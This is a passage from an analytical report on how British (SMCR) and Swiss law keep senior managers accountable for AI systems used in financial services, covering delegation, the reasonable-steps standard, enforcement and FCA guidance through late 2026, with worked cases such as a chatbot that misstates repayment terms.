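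Once the delegate has started, the senior manager must make sure that reports arrive and question them where appropriate. If progress is slow or an explanation is unconvincing, the manager may have to step in personally, for instance by adding staff, giving the job to someone else or getting outside help. The FCA lists typical breaches, including disregarding an issue after delegating it, failing to require adequate reports, and accepting implausible explanations without testing them. The same applies whether the delegate is an employee or an outside contractor.

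The FCA also recognises in its guidance that some judgements will prove wrong in hindsight. It does not treat a delegation as a breach if the senior manager considered it properly and reached a reasonable conclusion.

Managers below senior level have a similar duty under the general conduct rule on skill, care and diligence. According to the FCA, a manager breaches the rule by failing to take reasonable steps to delegate to an appropriate person and oversee that person effectively. A head of data science must therefore oversee the engineers much as the chief operations officer must oversee the head of data science.

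### The Swiss parallel in company law

In Switzerland the closest equivalent is in general company law, which covers companies in every industry. Article 716a of the Swiss *Code of Obligations* lists duties that the board of a company limited by shares cannot transfer. They include the company's organisation and overall management, the appointment and dismissal of the people who run it, and the overall supervision of those people, particularly their compliance with the law.

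The board can still delegate much despite this list. Unless the company's articles of association provide otherwise, Article 716b lets the board delegate management to an executive board under written regulations that define each body's duties and how it reports. Article 716a also lets the board assign committees or individual members to prepare and implement its resolutions or monitor transactions, as long as all members receive appropriate reports. A bank's board can thus let the executives choose a lending model, and the executives can let the model decide on loans, but the board must still supervise the executives.

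Under Article 754, board members and executives are liable to the company, its shareholders and its creditors for damage they cause by intentionally or negligently breaching their duties. If they delegate a task to "another governing officer" and are authorised to do so, they are liable for losses that officer causes unless they can prove that they took due care in selecting, instructing and supervising the officer. According to a legal overview by IPG, they must prove that the officer was suitable by education, qualifications and character, received the instructions needed to do the task correctly, and was properly supervised.

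This is close to SC3, which also requires a suitable delegate and oversight, but the consequences differ. SC3 is a regulatory rule, so the FCA can act on a breach even if it caused no financial loss. Article 754 lets the company, its shareholders and its creditors claim damages. Someone refused a mortgage because of a faulty model is normally neither a shareholder nor a creditor of the bank, and so has no claim under Article 754.

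Swiss law is harsher than British law on the burden of proof. In Britain the burden lies with the regulators, but a Swiss executive who delegated to another officer must prove that they were careful. An executive who supervised well but kept no record of it could lose such a case.

### The argument for non-delegation

Neither regulator has published a complete argument for why responsibility stays behind when an AI system decides, but the rules suggest one:

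1. The law gives the firm, and in Britain also a named senior manager, a duty to keep part of the business under control.
2. Nobody can end a duty of this kind by arranging for someone or something else to do the work.
3. A manager who lets an AI system decide still has the power to limit it, check it or switch it off.
4. The system cannot take over the duty, because no regulator can approve it, fine it or ban it.
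5. If the duty lapsed whenever a system decided, a firm could escape accountability by automating.

It follows that the duty stays with the firm and the manager.

Existing law in both countries supports the claim that delegating work does not end a duty, and nobody disputes that regulators cannot discipline software. The claim about power is easier to challenge. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that detailed checks on a supplier's "black box" may not be realistic. It also notes that the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which reported on AI in finance in January 2026, heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools.

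A manager who cannot examine a system can usually still refuse to use it, or restrict it to decisions where mistakes do little harm. Even that can be difficult, for example when a foreign parent company imposes one model on all its branches. FCA guidance covers a very similar situation, in which an overseas firm sets the strategy for its British branch. Under it, the responsible senior manager should assess the effect on the branch, take reasonable steps to carry out the strategy lawfully, and promptly tell the regulator if they think the strategy is likely to break the rules. A manager with little power over a decision therefore still has a duty, though a correspondingly smaller one.

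If delegation should not be a way to escape accountability, somebody must answer for automated decisions, but that could be the firm alone, as it mostly is in Switzerland. Holding a named senior manager accountable as well requires a further reason. Britain's reason was the failure to hold individual bankers to account after the 2008 financial crisis.

Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

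### An AI system is not a person

SC3 requires that any delegation be to an appropriate person, and an AI system is neither a natural nor a legal person. The FCA's guidance refers throughout to "individuals", and the FCA assesses a delegation partly by the delegate's competence, knowledge, seniority and past record. Software can have a past record, but seniority hardly applies to it.

The more plausible literal reading of SC3 is that it doesn't cover handing a decision to a system, since no system qualifies as an appropriate person. A senior manager might then argue that they delegated nothing and so had no delegate to oversee. The rule could also be read to mean that a senior manager may never let a system decide, but that can't be right, because the regulators have long accepted automated trading and credit scoring.

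The argument fails because two other rules apply with or without delegation. SC1 requires reasonable steps to keep the business under effective control, and SC2 requires reasonable steps to keep it compliant with regulatory requirements. In its guidance on SC2, the FCA expects operating procedures and systems suited to the nature, scale and complexity of the business. If problems appear, the senior manager should ensure that someone deals with them promptly, which may mean investigating whether a system failed and getting an expert opinion on how well it works.

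An AI system that screens payments for fraud is one of these controls, and the senior manager must take reasonable steps to keep it effective. A lending model is better described as part of the business that needs controls, but the duty is the same. Most firms also have a human delegate, such as the head of the team that runs the model, and SC3 covers how the senior manager chooses and oversees that person.

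The objection may even leave the senior manager worse off. A manager who delegates to a capable colleague can rely to some extent on that colleague's judgement and candour, including their willingness to admit a mistake. With a model, the manager can rely only on the evidence that people have gathered about it, and if nobody has tested it, there is no such evidence.

Swiss law has a similar gap in its wording. Under Article 716b, a listed company can delegate the management of its business only to natural persons, so its board could not appoint an AI system as chief executive. Running a credit model inside a department is not delegation of that kind, and the model is not a "governing officer". The part of Article 754 on delegated tasks, with its defence of careful selection, instruction and supervision, therefore does not literally apply. An executive who failed to control the model could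 still be liable for negligently breaching their own duties. FINMA's statement avoids the problem because it mentions AI by name.

### Whether managers become guarantors

If managers cannot pass on responsibility, they might seem to guarantee every output of systems that make thousands of decisions a day. Nobody could sensibly accept a job on those terms, and firms would have a strong reason to avoid useful tools.

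The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a senior manager who approves a tool that performed well in tests, after being advised that technical limits could make it behave unexpectedly in some cases. The manager's firm takes imperfect precautions. Average processing time falls from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same result as before. In the other 5% of cases, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the senior manager is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable under the current regime.

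The wording of the rules favours the senior manager, because all three conduct rules discussed here require reasonable steps, and a person can take those and still get a bad result. Swiss law also sets a standard of care. Article 717 of the Code of Obligations, available in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 30 March 1911* (1911), requires board members and managers to act with all due diligence, and Article 754 makes them liable only for intentional or negligent breaches.

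Article 399 of the same Code covers agents who carry out business for a client. An agent who passes the work on without permission is liable for the other person's actions "as if they were his own", in the translation by droit-bilingue.ch. An agent who had permission is liable only for carelessness in selecting and instructing that person. Swiss lawmakers therefore knew how to make a delegator guarantee another person's conduct, and in this article they did so only for unauthorised delegation.

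A duty of care also continues after launch, when the manager in the example is more exposed. The approval may well have been reasonable, given the test results. A month later, complaints from the 5% should be arriving. If the tool has handled 10,000 cases, about 500 customers have suffered, and the manager now has information that was not available at approval. Keeping the tool running unchanged is a new decision, and a good pilot does little to justify it.

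The benefits in the example are also smaller than they look. For 95% of customers, the tool reached the same result they would have got anyway, so they gained only time. If the firm could identify the risky cases in advance and send them to staff, it would keep nearly all of that gain and avoid much of the harm. A manager who never asked whether this was possible would have a weaker defence than one who asked and learned that it wasn't.

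The firm is closer to a guarantor, since it may have to compensate the 500 customers even if every manager acted carefully. It is less clear how much care an individual manager must take. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI in October 2026, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, finds that they do little to clarify what the regulators expect, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

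### Four cases

Suppose a head of data science lets a lending model retrain itself every week on the latest repayments. In a good year, when few borrowers default, the model gradually lends more freely without anyone approving the change. The head of data science has delegated the task of adjusting the model and, probably without noticing, some authority to decide how much risk the bank takes.

Retraining is not in itself a breach, but the model in use in June is no longer the one the bank approved in January. In Guidance 08/2024, FINMA stressed that institutions should check complex and important applications before use, after changes and, because today's systems adapt, on an ongoing basis. It also advised having a fallback in case the AI develops in the wrong direction. A careful head of data science would limit how far the results may move before a person reviews them, and would keep the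 previous version ready. In Britain, the chief operations officer would need to have known that the model retrained itself and to have asked for reports on the effects, and an officer who had never heard of the retraining would have to explain why.

When a committee approves a lending model, it takes over only the authority to approve it. The head of lending must still monitor the model in use, and the committee's members answer for their own part in the decision. According to the FCA, directors must act with due skill, care and diligence when they take part in meetings of the board or its committees and when they prepare papers for them. A director who recommended the model and left a failed test out of the paper is in a very different position from one who asked about testing and received a false answer.

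Swiss law draws the same distinction when it divides damages. Under Article 759 of the Code of Obligations, each person is liable together with the others only as far as the damage is attributable to them personally, given their own fault and the circumstances. Committee approval creates a danger that everyone assumes someone else will monitor the model afterwards. In Britain that could breach SC1, because the FCA counts failing to take reasonable steps to divide responsibilities clearly as an example of poor control.

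If a claims manager accepts every recommendation unread, the system is making the decisions, even though on paper it only recommends and the manager has delegated nothing. A log of 300 approvals in twenty minutes, or one every four seconds, would show this. The manager still has the authority to decide, and the liability that goes with it, but isn't using the authority.

A firm can reasonably pay small claims without reading each one if it has openly decided to automate them and staff check a sample. The failure here is that the firm believes it has a human check when it does not. The senior manager above the claims manager could discover this fairly easily. FINMA considers it part of monitoring to analyse cases in which users ignored or changed an output, because such corrections can reveal a model's weaknesses. If staff have not corrected any of several thousand recommendations, either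 the model is very accurate or staff are not reading its recommendations, and someone has to recheck a sample to find out which.

A new head of claims inherits a system that a predecessor chose. The successor is not at fault for the original approval, but becomes responsible for the system's continued use when they take up the post. The FCA considers it appropriate for a departing senior manager to prepare comprehensive handover notes, covering at least the ongoing matters that a successor would reasonably expect to know about. These include a rise in complaints about the claims model. If the notes omit it, the successor has a good explanation for missing it in the first few weeks, but not after a year without asking how the model was performing.

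The post may also be vacant for a while as the model continues to decide claims. The FCA expects the senior manager who oversees the post to arrange suitable cover, and suggests that it may be appropriate to limit or suspend the activity if they cannot. The previous holder remains answerable for their own time in charge. In Switzerland, a claim for damages under Article 754 generally expires three years after the injured party learns of the damage and who is liable for it, and at the latest ten years after the harmful conduct. A former executive could therefore face a claim over a model years after the company retired it.

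## Reasonable steps: how a senior manager's conduct is judged

To sanction a senior manager under the duty of responsibility, British regulators must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The failure of an AI system in the manager's area is not enough on its own. In cases involving AI, the dispute will usually be about whether the manager took reasonable steps.

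### What the regulator must prove

The FCA's power comes from the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 66A* (2000), and section 66B gives the PRA a matching power over dual-regulated firms. Under section 66A, a person is guilty of misconduct if any of three conditions is met. The duty of responsibility is Condition C.

| Ground | Whom it covers | Must the firm have broken a rule? | What the FCA must prove about the person |
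|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | Directors and most staff | No | They broke a conduct rule |
| Condition B | Directors and employees, including senior managers | Yes | They were knowingly concerned in the firm's breach |
| Condition C | Senior managers only | Yes | They were responsible for the activity and did not take reasonable steps |

Condition B seldom applies to a faulty model, because the people in charge usually don't know about the fault until it has caused harm. Condition C covers a manager who didn't know about the fault but should have prevented the breach.

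The firm must have broken a "relevant requirement", which mainly means one imposed by or under the Act, such as an FCA rule. If a bank's lending model discriminates against women, a breach of the Equality Act is not enough on its own. The FCA would also have to show that the bank broke a financial rule, for instance one on systems and controls.

The manager must have been responsible, at the time of the breach, for managing "any" of the activities in which it occurred. One bad update can therefore expose both the head of lending and the chief operations officer. A manager who left in May is not accountable under Condition C for a breach that began in June, although the FCA could still examine their earlier conduct under Condition A.

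Reasonable steps are those that would avoid the breach "occurring (or continuing)". A manager who was not at fault when a model went live can therefore be at fault later for leaving it running.

The FCA has to show that each element is more likely true than not. Its investigators take a contested case to the Regulatory Decisions Committee, whose members had no part in the investigation. A manager who disagrees with the committee's decision can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court that considers the evidence afresh.

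### The reversed burden of proof

Parliament originally meant to put the burden of proof on senior managers. Under the 2013 Act that created the regime, a manager whose area had broken a rule would have been guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had recommended this because regulators had struggled to establish what individual bankers knew and did before 2008.

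The government decided to drop the reversed burden of proof in October 2015, when it was preparing to extend the regime from banks to tens of thousands of other firms, because it considered the reversal disproportionate for small brokers and advisers. The regulators supported the change, while opponents in Parliament called it a concession to the banks. The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 moved the burden from the manager to the regulator, which must now prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps. The amendment took effect on 10 May 2016, nine weeks after the regime began for banks, and no manager had to defend themselves under the original version.

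The burden of proof matters more for AI than for most other parts of a business. If a bank kept no record of how it tested a model, a manager facing the reversed burden would probably have lost. Now the missing records are a problem first for the regulator, whose investigators have to reconstruct what the manager knew from emails, committee papers and interviews. But a manager gains little from deliberately keeping poor records, because the FCA can treat missing reports as evidence that nobody was controlling the model, and the manager has no documents to rebut it.

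### How the FCA judges the steps

The FCA set out its approach in 2017, in guidance that is now part of its manual on decisions and penalties. The FCA considers what a competent manager would have done at that time, in that person's position and with their responsibilities. It says it will not apply standards retrospectively or with hindsight.

Many of the factors the FCA considers concern information, such as whether the manager took reasonable care over the information available and reached a reasonable conclusion from it. The FCA also considers what they should have known, including any concerns the regulators had raised, and whether they dealt with suspected problems promptly. Managers should take steps to understand the activities they are responsible for, ask for explanations and get an independent opinion where appropriate. There is more dispute over how well they must understand the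 workings of an opaque model.

The FCA also looks at whether the manager delegated to a suitable person and oversaw them, whether staff knew whom to report to, and whether the firm had proper ways of checking its employees' competence. A manager who takes over an area should assess its controls at the start and keep monitoring them, and one who leaves should arrange an orderly handover. The FCA considers all this in light of the nature, scale and complexity of the business. The FCA's list of factors isn't exhaustive, and a manager can fall short on one without being guilty of misconduct.

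The promise not to judge managers with hindsight protects them from blame for AI failures that nobody foresaw, but for a shorter time than it would with older technology. A way of tricking a chatbot into revealing customers' data may be unknown when a manager approves the chatbot and common knowledge six months later, so the manager needs a way to hear about it.

For breaches of the conduct rules, the FCA also requires personal culpability, meaning that the person's conduct was deliberate or fell below a reasonable standard. Addleshaw Goddard considers this hard to apply to a manager who makes a "deliberate" decision to introduce a tool that later behaves unreasonably. This is less difficult than it appears, because launching a tool on purpose is an ordinary business decision and becomes deliberate misconduct only if the manager knew that the launch would break a rule. Otherwise, the question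 is whether the launch was careless, which depends on the evidence the manager had.

The same firm finds part of the answer in enforcement cases about older computer systems. It concludes from them that senior managers must think carefully about what a tool is for, understand what it depends on, assess how staff prepared and tested it, take care over its approval and evaluate how well it performs in use. The list is sensible, but it would apply equally to a new payroll system, and it doesn't help a manager decide whether a 2% error rate is acceptable or how many test cases are enough.

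### The enforcement record

Regulators have sanctioned few people under the regime. By early 2021, five years after it began, the FCA had opened 34 investigations into senior managers. One had led to a penalty and 11 had ended without action, according to figures the FCA released under freedom of information law.

That penalty was against Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, whom the FCA and the PRA fined a total of £642,430 in May 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In April 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a retail bank, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system that an outside supplier had built. In June 2025, in a second case against Staley, the Upper Tribunal upheld an industry ban and set a fine of about £1.1 million because he had approved a letter that misled the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

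All three penalties rested on the conduct rules, and only the TSB penalty concerned controlling technology. By mid-2025 neither regulator had published a penalty based on the duty of responsibility itself, so no decided case shows how much a manager must do to satisfy Condition C.

There is also no known case of either regulator sanctioning a senior manager over an AI system. *AI regulation in financial services FCA developments and emerging enforcement risks* (2025), on the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, treats such cases as a future possibility. It expects them to arise from failures to meet existing obligations, starting with poor governance and oversight by boards and senior managers. *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, adds poor data to the likely grounds. It says that the FCA sees data quality as a core conduct risk, and that firms should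 understand where training data came from and how performance drifts over time. An executive who left data entirely to the engineers would have a weak defence if a model had learned from unrepresentative customers.

A case from before the regime shows how hard it is to prove that a manager did too little. The FCA's predecessor fined John Pottage, who ran the British wealth management business of the Swiss bank UBS, £100,000 for failing to take reasonable steps to deal with weak controls. He had started a thorough review of the business some ten months after taking the job, and the regulator argued that he should have started it sooner. Before that, he had been investigating problems and correcting them one at a time. In 2012 the Upper Tribunal threw out the fine because the regulator had not proved that this approach was unreasonable given what he knew.

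The Pottage decision should reassure a manager who inherits a collection of old models and works through them in order of risk. It is less reassuring for a manager who keeps finding errors in the same model and treats each as a one-off. At some point, repeated errors suggest a deeper problem with the model, and the reasonable response is to look for it.

There may be few penalties because managers have become more careful, because the burden of proof discourages regulators from bringing cases, or because firms remove people before an investigation gets that far. The record alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

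### Whether personal accountability changes behaviour

The PRA evaluated the regime in December 2020, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. These firms were describing themselves to their own supervisor, however, so they had an incentive to say that its flagship reform had worked.

The FCA's August 2019 review of the banking sector was more mixed. Senior managers were generally clear about what they were accountable for, and firms had taken the change seriously, but many firms could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. This suggests the regime worked best for the few people with a statement of responsibilities. The engineers and analysts who build and monitor models are mostly below that level.

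Neither review could compare banks under the regime with similar banks outside it. Britain also tightened its rules on bankers' bonuses in 2016, requiring banks to hold back part of senior managers' variable pay for at least seven years. If executives behaved better afterwards, it is hard to say which reform caused the change. The evidence suggests that naming the people responsible makes them ask more questions and keep better records, but it doesn't establish that customers suffer less harm.

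The evidence on AI is newer and mixed. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the House of Commons Treasury Committee appears to have heard that worry about personal liability, combined with unclear rules, may be holding back the adoption of some AI tools. If so, the regime does influence managers, but not always usefully. For example, a manager who rejects a fraud model because of the personal risk may leave customers with a worse one.

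Firms have nevertheless adopted AI quickly, and in October 2026 the FCA found that governance was lagging behind (Wraight, 2026, *Data Quality for AI Governance*). The weaknesses included unclear accountability, which the SMCR was meant to solve. A firm can evidently have an approved senior manager for every area and still not know who should stop a particular model.

### From the AI Update to the call for guidance

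The FCA first responded to questions about AI in its *AI Update* of April 2024. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, the FCA addressed the government's principle of accountability and governance by relying on the SMCR, the minimum conditions for holding a licence, its general principles for businesses and its rules on systems and controls. It also pointed to the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and to the complaints rules for people who want to challenge a decision.

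A senior manager could use the Update to find the relevant rules, but not to learn how much testing would satisfy them. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* notes that the FCA had already consulted on whether managers needed specific guidance on how their duty to take reasonable steps extends to AI.

On 20 January 2026 the Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on accountability under the SMCR for harm caused through AI, including the level of assurance expected from senior managers.

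"Assurance" here means the evidence a manager should have before relying on a system. A manager might accept the developers' word that a model works, ask an independent team to check it, or pay an outside firm to do so. These options differ greatly in cost, and a manager who picks a cheap one wants to know whether the FCA will later call it unreasonable. A week after the committee's recommendation, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that lawyers were making the same request.

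The industry was less united than the lawyers. In *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, its response to the regulator's review of AI in retail finance, the trade body TheCityUK wrote that its members wanted clarity on how the SMCR applies to particular uses, especially where unregulated suppliers are involved. Some members favoured non-binding worked scenarios, but others feared that these would become rules in practice. Their fear is understandable, since a compliance department given an official example of good practice will usually copy it, whether or not it suits the firm.

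The committee published the official responses on 16 April 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, the Treasury replied that existing rules required firms to manage technology risks, including those of AI. The Bank of England rejected the committee's description of its approach as "wait and see". It said that AI would be a key topic in the PRA's supervision during 2026, and that it would build on its model risk principles for banks. The FCA said that the 2024 Update had set out how the SMCR and the Consumer Duty apply.

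That reply gave little help to a manager who wanted to know what level of assurance was enough. The committee made its recommendation 21 months after the Update came out, so it evidently did not think the Update had settled the matter. But the FCA also promised further guidance, and in May it asked firms what good practice with AI looks like. Ropes & Gray (2026) advised firms in the meantime to be ready to show how their AI governance worked in practice. According to FOW (2026), an FCA official, Alex Smith, wrote in June that the regulator was talking to firms about governance, model testing, customer outcomes and explainability, and wanted the publication to draw on the latest examples.

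The Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which the FCA commissioned, also left the senior managers regime unchanged, though A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected clarification of how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

### The FCA's examples of October 2026

The FCA published its examples on 19 October 2026 under the title *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*. They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working through disruption). LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes them as help for firms that had found it hard to apply the existing framework in new and untested situations.

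According to the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), the examples come from talks with industry, supervisory work and the FCA's AI Lab. The Lab includes AI Live Testing, in which firms try out systems with the regulator's support, and a "Supercharged Sandbox", which gives them data and computing power for experiments. Firms that volunteer for such programmes are probably more careful than average, so the examples can show what a well-run firm can do, but not how common bad practice is.

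According to Wraight, the FCA found three failings in governance and accountability: weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Each corresponds fairly directly to a factor used to judge a senior manager. Weak oversight corresponds to failing to question a delegate, and unclear accountability to reporting lines that staff don't understand. A gap in monitoring means that the manager lacks the information needed to notice a breach. Insurance Post's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026) reports that the publication also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers. This warning matters for managers who have accepted a supplier's assurances without checking them.

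Good practice would instead mean that someone has the authority to stop a system, reports show how it treats customers, and managers ask questions about those reports. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone argued that insurers use AI in both customer-facing and back-office work and need different controls for each. An insurer that puts every tool through the same approval form will waste effort on the harmless ones and look too briefly at those that decide claims.

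The examples are not rules, and a manager does not commit misconduct just by departing from them. The examples can still affect a case, because the FCA may use such material to show what a person could reasonably have known when they acted. From 19 October 2026, a senior manager will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger of unclear accountability for a model. Someone who approved a system in September 2026 has a better excuse for the approval, but not for failing to review the system afterwards.

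Supervisors will probably use the examples well before any tribunal does. Latham & Watkins expect closer scrutiny and advise firms to compare each use of AI with the good and poor practices.

### Principles or detailed rules

David Rundle of BCLP wrote in Investment Week in November 2026 that the examples shed little light on the FCA's expectations. His criticism matters because the committee had asked about individuals. Poor monitoring at a firm could be the fault of the head of lending, the chief risk officer or nobody in particular, and deciding which requires a judgement about what each manager could reasonably have done.

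The FCA prefers general principles to detailed rules for AI. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* reports that the FCA told the Treasury Committee regulation should remain technology-neutral and focus on outcomes. This preference is sensible because a rule written for the credit models of 2023 would not have covered the agents of 2026. A fixed standard, such as a required number of test cases, would also be too strict for a tool that sorts emails and too lax for one that refuses mortgages. Detailed rules also encourage managers to do what is on the list and then stop thinking, which is roughly the habit the SMCR was meant to break.

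But these are mostly arguments against binding rules, and the committee had asked for guidance. The FCA already illustrates the conduct rules with short scenarios, such as one in which a senior manager gives a complex problem to an overstretched compliance department. It could add a scenario about a manager who approves a model based on a supplier's test results, and say whether the approval was reasonable and which extra facts would change the answer. The scenario would not be binding, and it would not become outdated quickly because it would be more about the manager's behaviour than the technology.

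The members of TheCityUK who feared that examples would harden into requirements have a point here too. If the FCA described one manager's independent review as reasonable, every bank might buy one. The FCA could reduce that risk by publishing several scenarios, with different answers for small and large firms. On balance, Rundle's criticism seems fair about individuals, but the FCA's approach is easier to defend for the systems themselves.

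### A chatbot that misstates repayment terms

Suppose a British bank uses a chatbot to answer questions from people with personal loans. After an update, it starts telling some of them that they may skip one payment a year at no cost, although the bank charges a fee and reports the missed payment to credit reference agencies. The chatbot gives the wrong answer to 3,000 customers over two weeks before the bank corrects it. The FCA considers action against the head of retail lending.

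The FCA would have little difficulty proving a breach. Its consumer credit rules require a lender's communications to be clear, fair and not misleading, and a false statement about charges is misleading even if the bank was careful. The Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A line at the bottom of the screen telling customers to check their contracts would hardly help the bank, since it offered the chatbot to answer such questions. The head of lending would escape Condition C at this stage only if the bank had broken no rule, for instance because the answers were correct for the loans these customers had.

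To decide whether the head of lending was responsible, the FCA would read their statement of responsibilities and the bank's responsibilities map, then find out how the work was divided in practice. If the statement covers personal loans, including communications with borrowers, the head of lending is responsible. They would have a good defence if the bank had formally assigned all its digital channels to another senior manager who actually ran them. An informal understanding that the chatbot "belongs to IT" would not be enough. If the head of lending took up the post on the eighth day, they could be held responsible only for the part of the breach after that.

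**The steps.** The outcome would depend mainly on facts such as these:

| Stage | Facts that would help to clear the manager | Facts that would count against the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Staff put realistic repayment questions to the new version and checked the answers against the contracts | Staff tested only whether the chatbot stayed online |
| Limits on use | The chatbot was set to pass questions about missed payments to an employee, but a hidden fault disabled the transfer | The manager rejected this limit to save money without asking about the risk |
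| Monitoring | Staff read a sample of conversations every day and had clear instructions to report errors | Reports showed only the number of chats and the average customer rating |
| Response | The manager had the chatbot switched off on the day they learned of the error | The manager left it running while engineers worked on a correction |

A manager's explanation is easiest to check when it concerns testing. Suppose 50,000 customers asked about repayments during the two weeks, which would mean the chatbot misled 6% of them. If staff had asked the new version 50 similar questions, chosen at random, the chance of getting at least one wrong answer would have been 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. With 500 questions, getting no wrong answers would have been practically impossible. A manager who relies on a test of that size that found no wrong answers therefore has to explain why it missed the error.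 Perhaps the bank changed the chatbot again after testing, or the test questions were unlike those that customers ask. Either explanation might clear the manager if they had asked about that possibility at the time and received a convincing but false answer.

The manager doesn't need to have predicted this particular mistake. But getting loan terms wrong is one of the most obvious ways a lending chatbot can fail, so the promise to avoid hindsight gives little protection to a manager who never had the chatbot tested for such errors.

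Monitoring is harder to judge. Suppose 11 customers complain on the fourth day, but the complaints team files them under "website problems" and the manager hears nothing until the fourteenth. The delay is probably not the manager's fault if the manager had set up a sensible reporting system and one employee misfiled the complaints, but it probably is if nobody had told the complaints team what to do with reports about the chatbot. The FCA's July 2026 findings on how firms monitor customer outcomes allow smaller firms to use a focused set of indicators if they can demonstrate how they find and deal with harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026). A small lender might manage with one employee reading twenty conversations each morning.

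The manager's position is far worse if they learned of the error on the fourth day and left the chatbot on. Roughly 2,100 of the 3,000 customers received the wrong answer over the next ten days. The manager could have protected nearly all of them by switching the chatbot off and asking staff to take the calls, which is expensive for a bank but possible. The FCA might then also rely on Condition B, because the manager knew about the misleading answers while the bank was giving them.

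Refunds and other remedies come after the breach, so they don't count as steps to avoid it. They still affect whether the FCA takes action and how large a penalty it seeks. A head of lending who has all 3,000 customers contacted, refunds the fees, corrects their credit records and promptly tells the FCA is unlikely to be fined. One who waits for customers to complain may also face questions under the conduct rules, which require staff at firms subject to the Consumer Duty to act to deliver good outcomes.

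The FCA would judge the chief operations officer separately on the same facts. If the head of lending had asked for tests of the repayment answers and the technology department had skipped them to meet a deadline, the head of lending might well have taken reasonable steps. The FCA would then have to prove that the chief operations officer had failed to take reasonable steps. That would be difficult if the bank had a working process for stopping untested releases and someone had bypassed it without the officer's knowledge.

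## How well a senior manager must understand the system

Senior managers have to control the risks in their areas, but nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its results. Innovate Finance, the trade body for British financial technology companies, argued during the House of Commons Treasury Committee's inquiry into AI that unexplainable models conflict with the SMCR, under which senior managers must show that they understood and controlled the risks. David Geale, the FCA's executive director for payments and digital finance, told MPs at a hearing on 15 October 2025 that "I did not understand it" is not a defence, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

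An MP had asked Geale whether the FCA would create a senior management function for AI, but his reply also addresses Innovate Finance's objection.

### Two meanings of "understand"

Innovate Finance's argument depends on three premises:

1. A senior manager must understand and control the risks in their area.
2. Nobody can understand the risks of a model without being able to explain how it reaches its results.
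3. Nobody can explain how some AI models reach theirs.

If all three are true, a senior manager who approves such a model fails in their duty on the day it goes live.

In Geale's account, a firm starts by deciding what a product is for, then sets the outcomes it should produce, measures them and shows the regulator the results. This doesn't require knowing how the model works internally. Ignorance doesn't excuse a manager who has done none of this, because that ignorance is itself the failure.

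Innovate Finance uses "understand" to mean knowing how the model works inside, while Geale mainly means knowing what it is supposed to do and whether it does it, so both can be right. Innovate Finance's second premise is weak because a manager can know a model's risks without knowing its mechanism, but only if somebody has gathered the evidence. Researchers still debate how paracetamol relieves pain, yet doctors prescribe it safely because they know from long experience which doses damage the liver.

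Geale's position also has a weakness, because a firm can see outcomes only after customers have experienced them, and only if it measures them. Geale conceded that the FCA would not spot a rogue piece of data itself and would rely on unexpected results or trends to reveal the problem. A model that produces bad outcomes for a small group of customers may barely change the averages, so a manager needs some idea of how the model could fail before deciding what to measure.

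According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA expects senior managers to understand the systems they knowingly deploy. Geale was less strict, saying that managers should understand what they are deploying "or" what they are seeking to achieve. He was speaking at a hearing rather than drafting a rule, so the "or" is only weak evidence of a looser standard, but elsewhere in his testimony he said that the FCA expects senior managers to focus on outcomes and test them.

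### What managers and specialists need to know

It helps to separate three kinds of knowledge about a system:

| Kind of knowledge | Question it answers about a lending model |
|---|---|
| Purpose, limits and failure modes | What is the model for, which applicants is it unsuited to, and how could it go wrong? |
| Drivers | Which facts about an applicant, such as missed payments, affected the result most? |
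| Mechanism | How do the model's internal calculations turn those facts into a result? |

The SMCR's general standards don't specify how well a senior manager must understand an AI system. Most plausibly, they require the manager to know its purpose, limits and failure modes. In its guidance on the conduct rules, the FCA accepts that a senior manager is unlikely to be an expert in every part of a complex business, but expects them to know the business well enough to understand the risks of its trading, credit or other activities. For example, a head of lending who has never asked which applicants a model misjudges doesn't know the risks of that lending.

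An example from the 2008 crisis shows why this knowledge matters more to a manager than the mathematics. At the hearing, the MP Chris Coghlan recalled auditing a bank's models of mortgage-backed investments in 2007 without knowing what was in them. He suspected that nobody at the bank knew either, except possibly the mathematicians who had built them. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, replied that these investments relied on one assumption, that mortgages in different places would not all go bad together. He said the institutions that lost heavily had misjudged this correlation and had not realised how much depended on it. An executive who could not follow the equations could still have asked what would happen if house prices fell everywhere at once.

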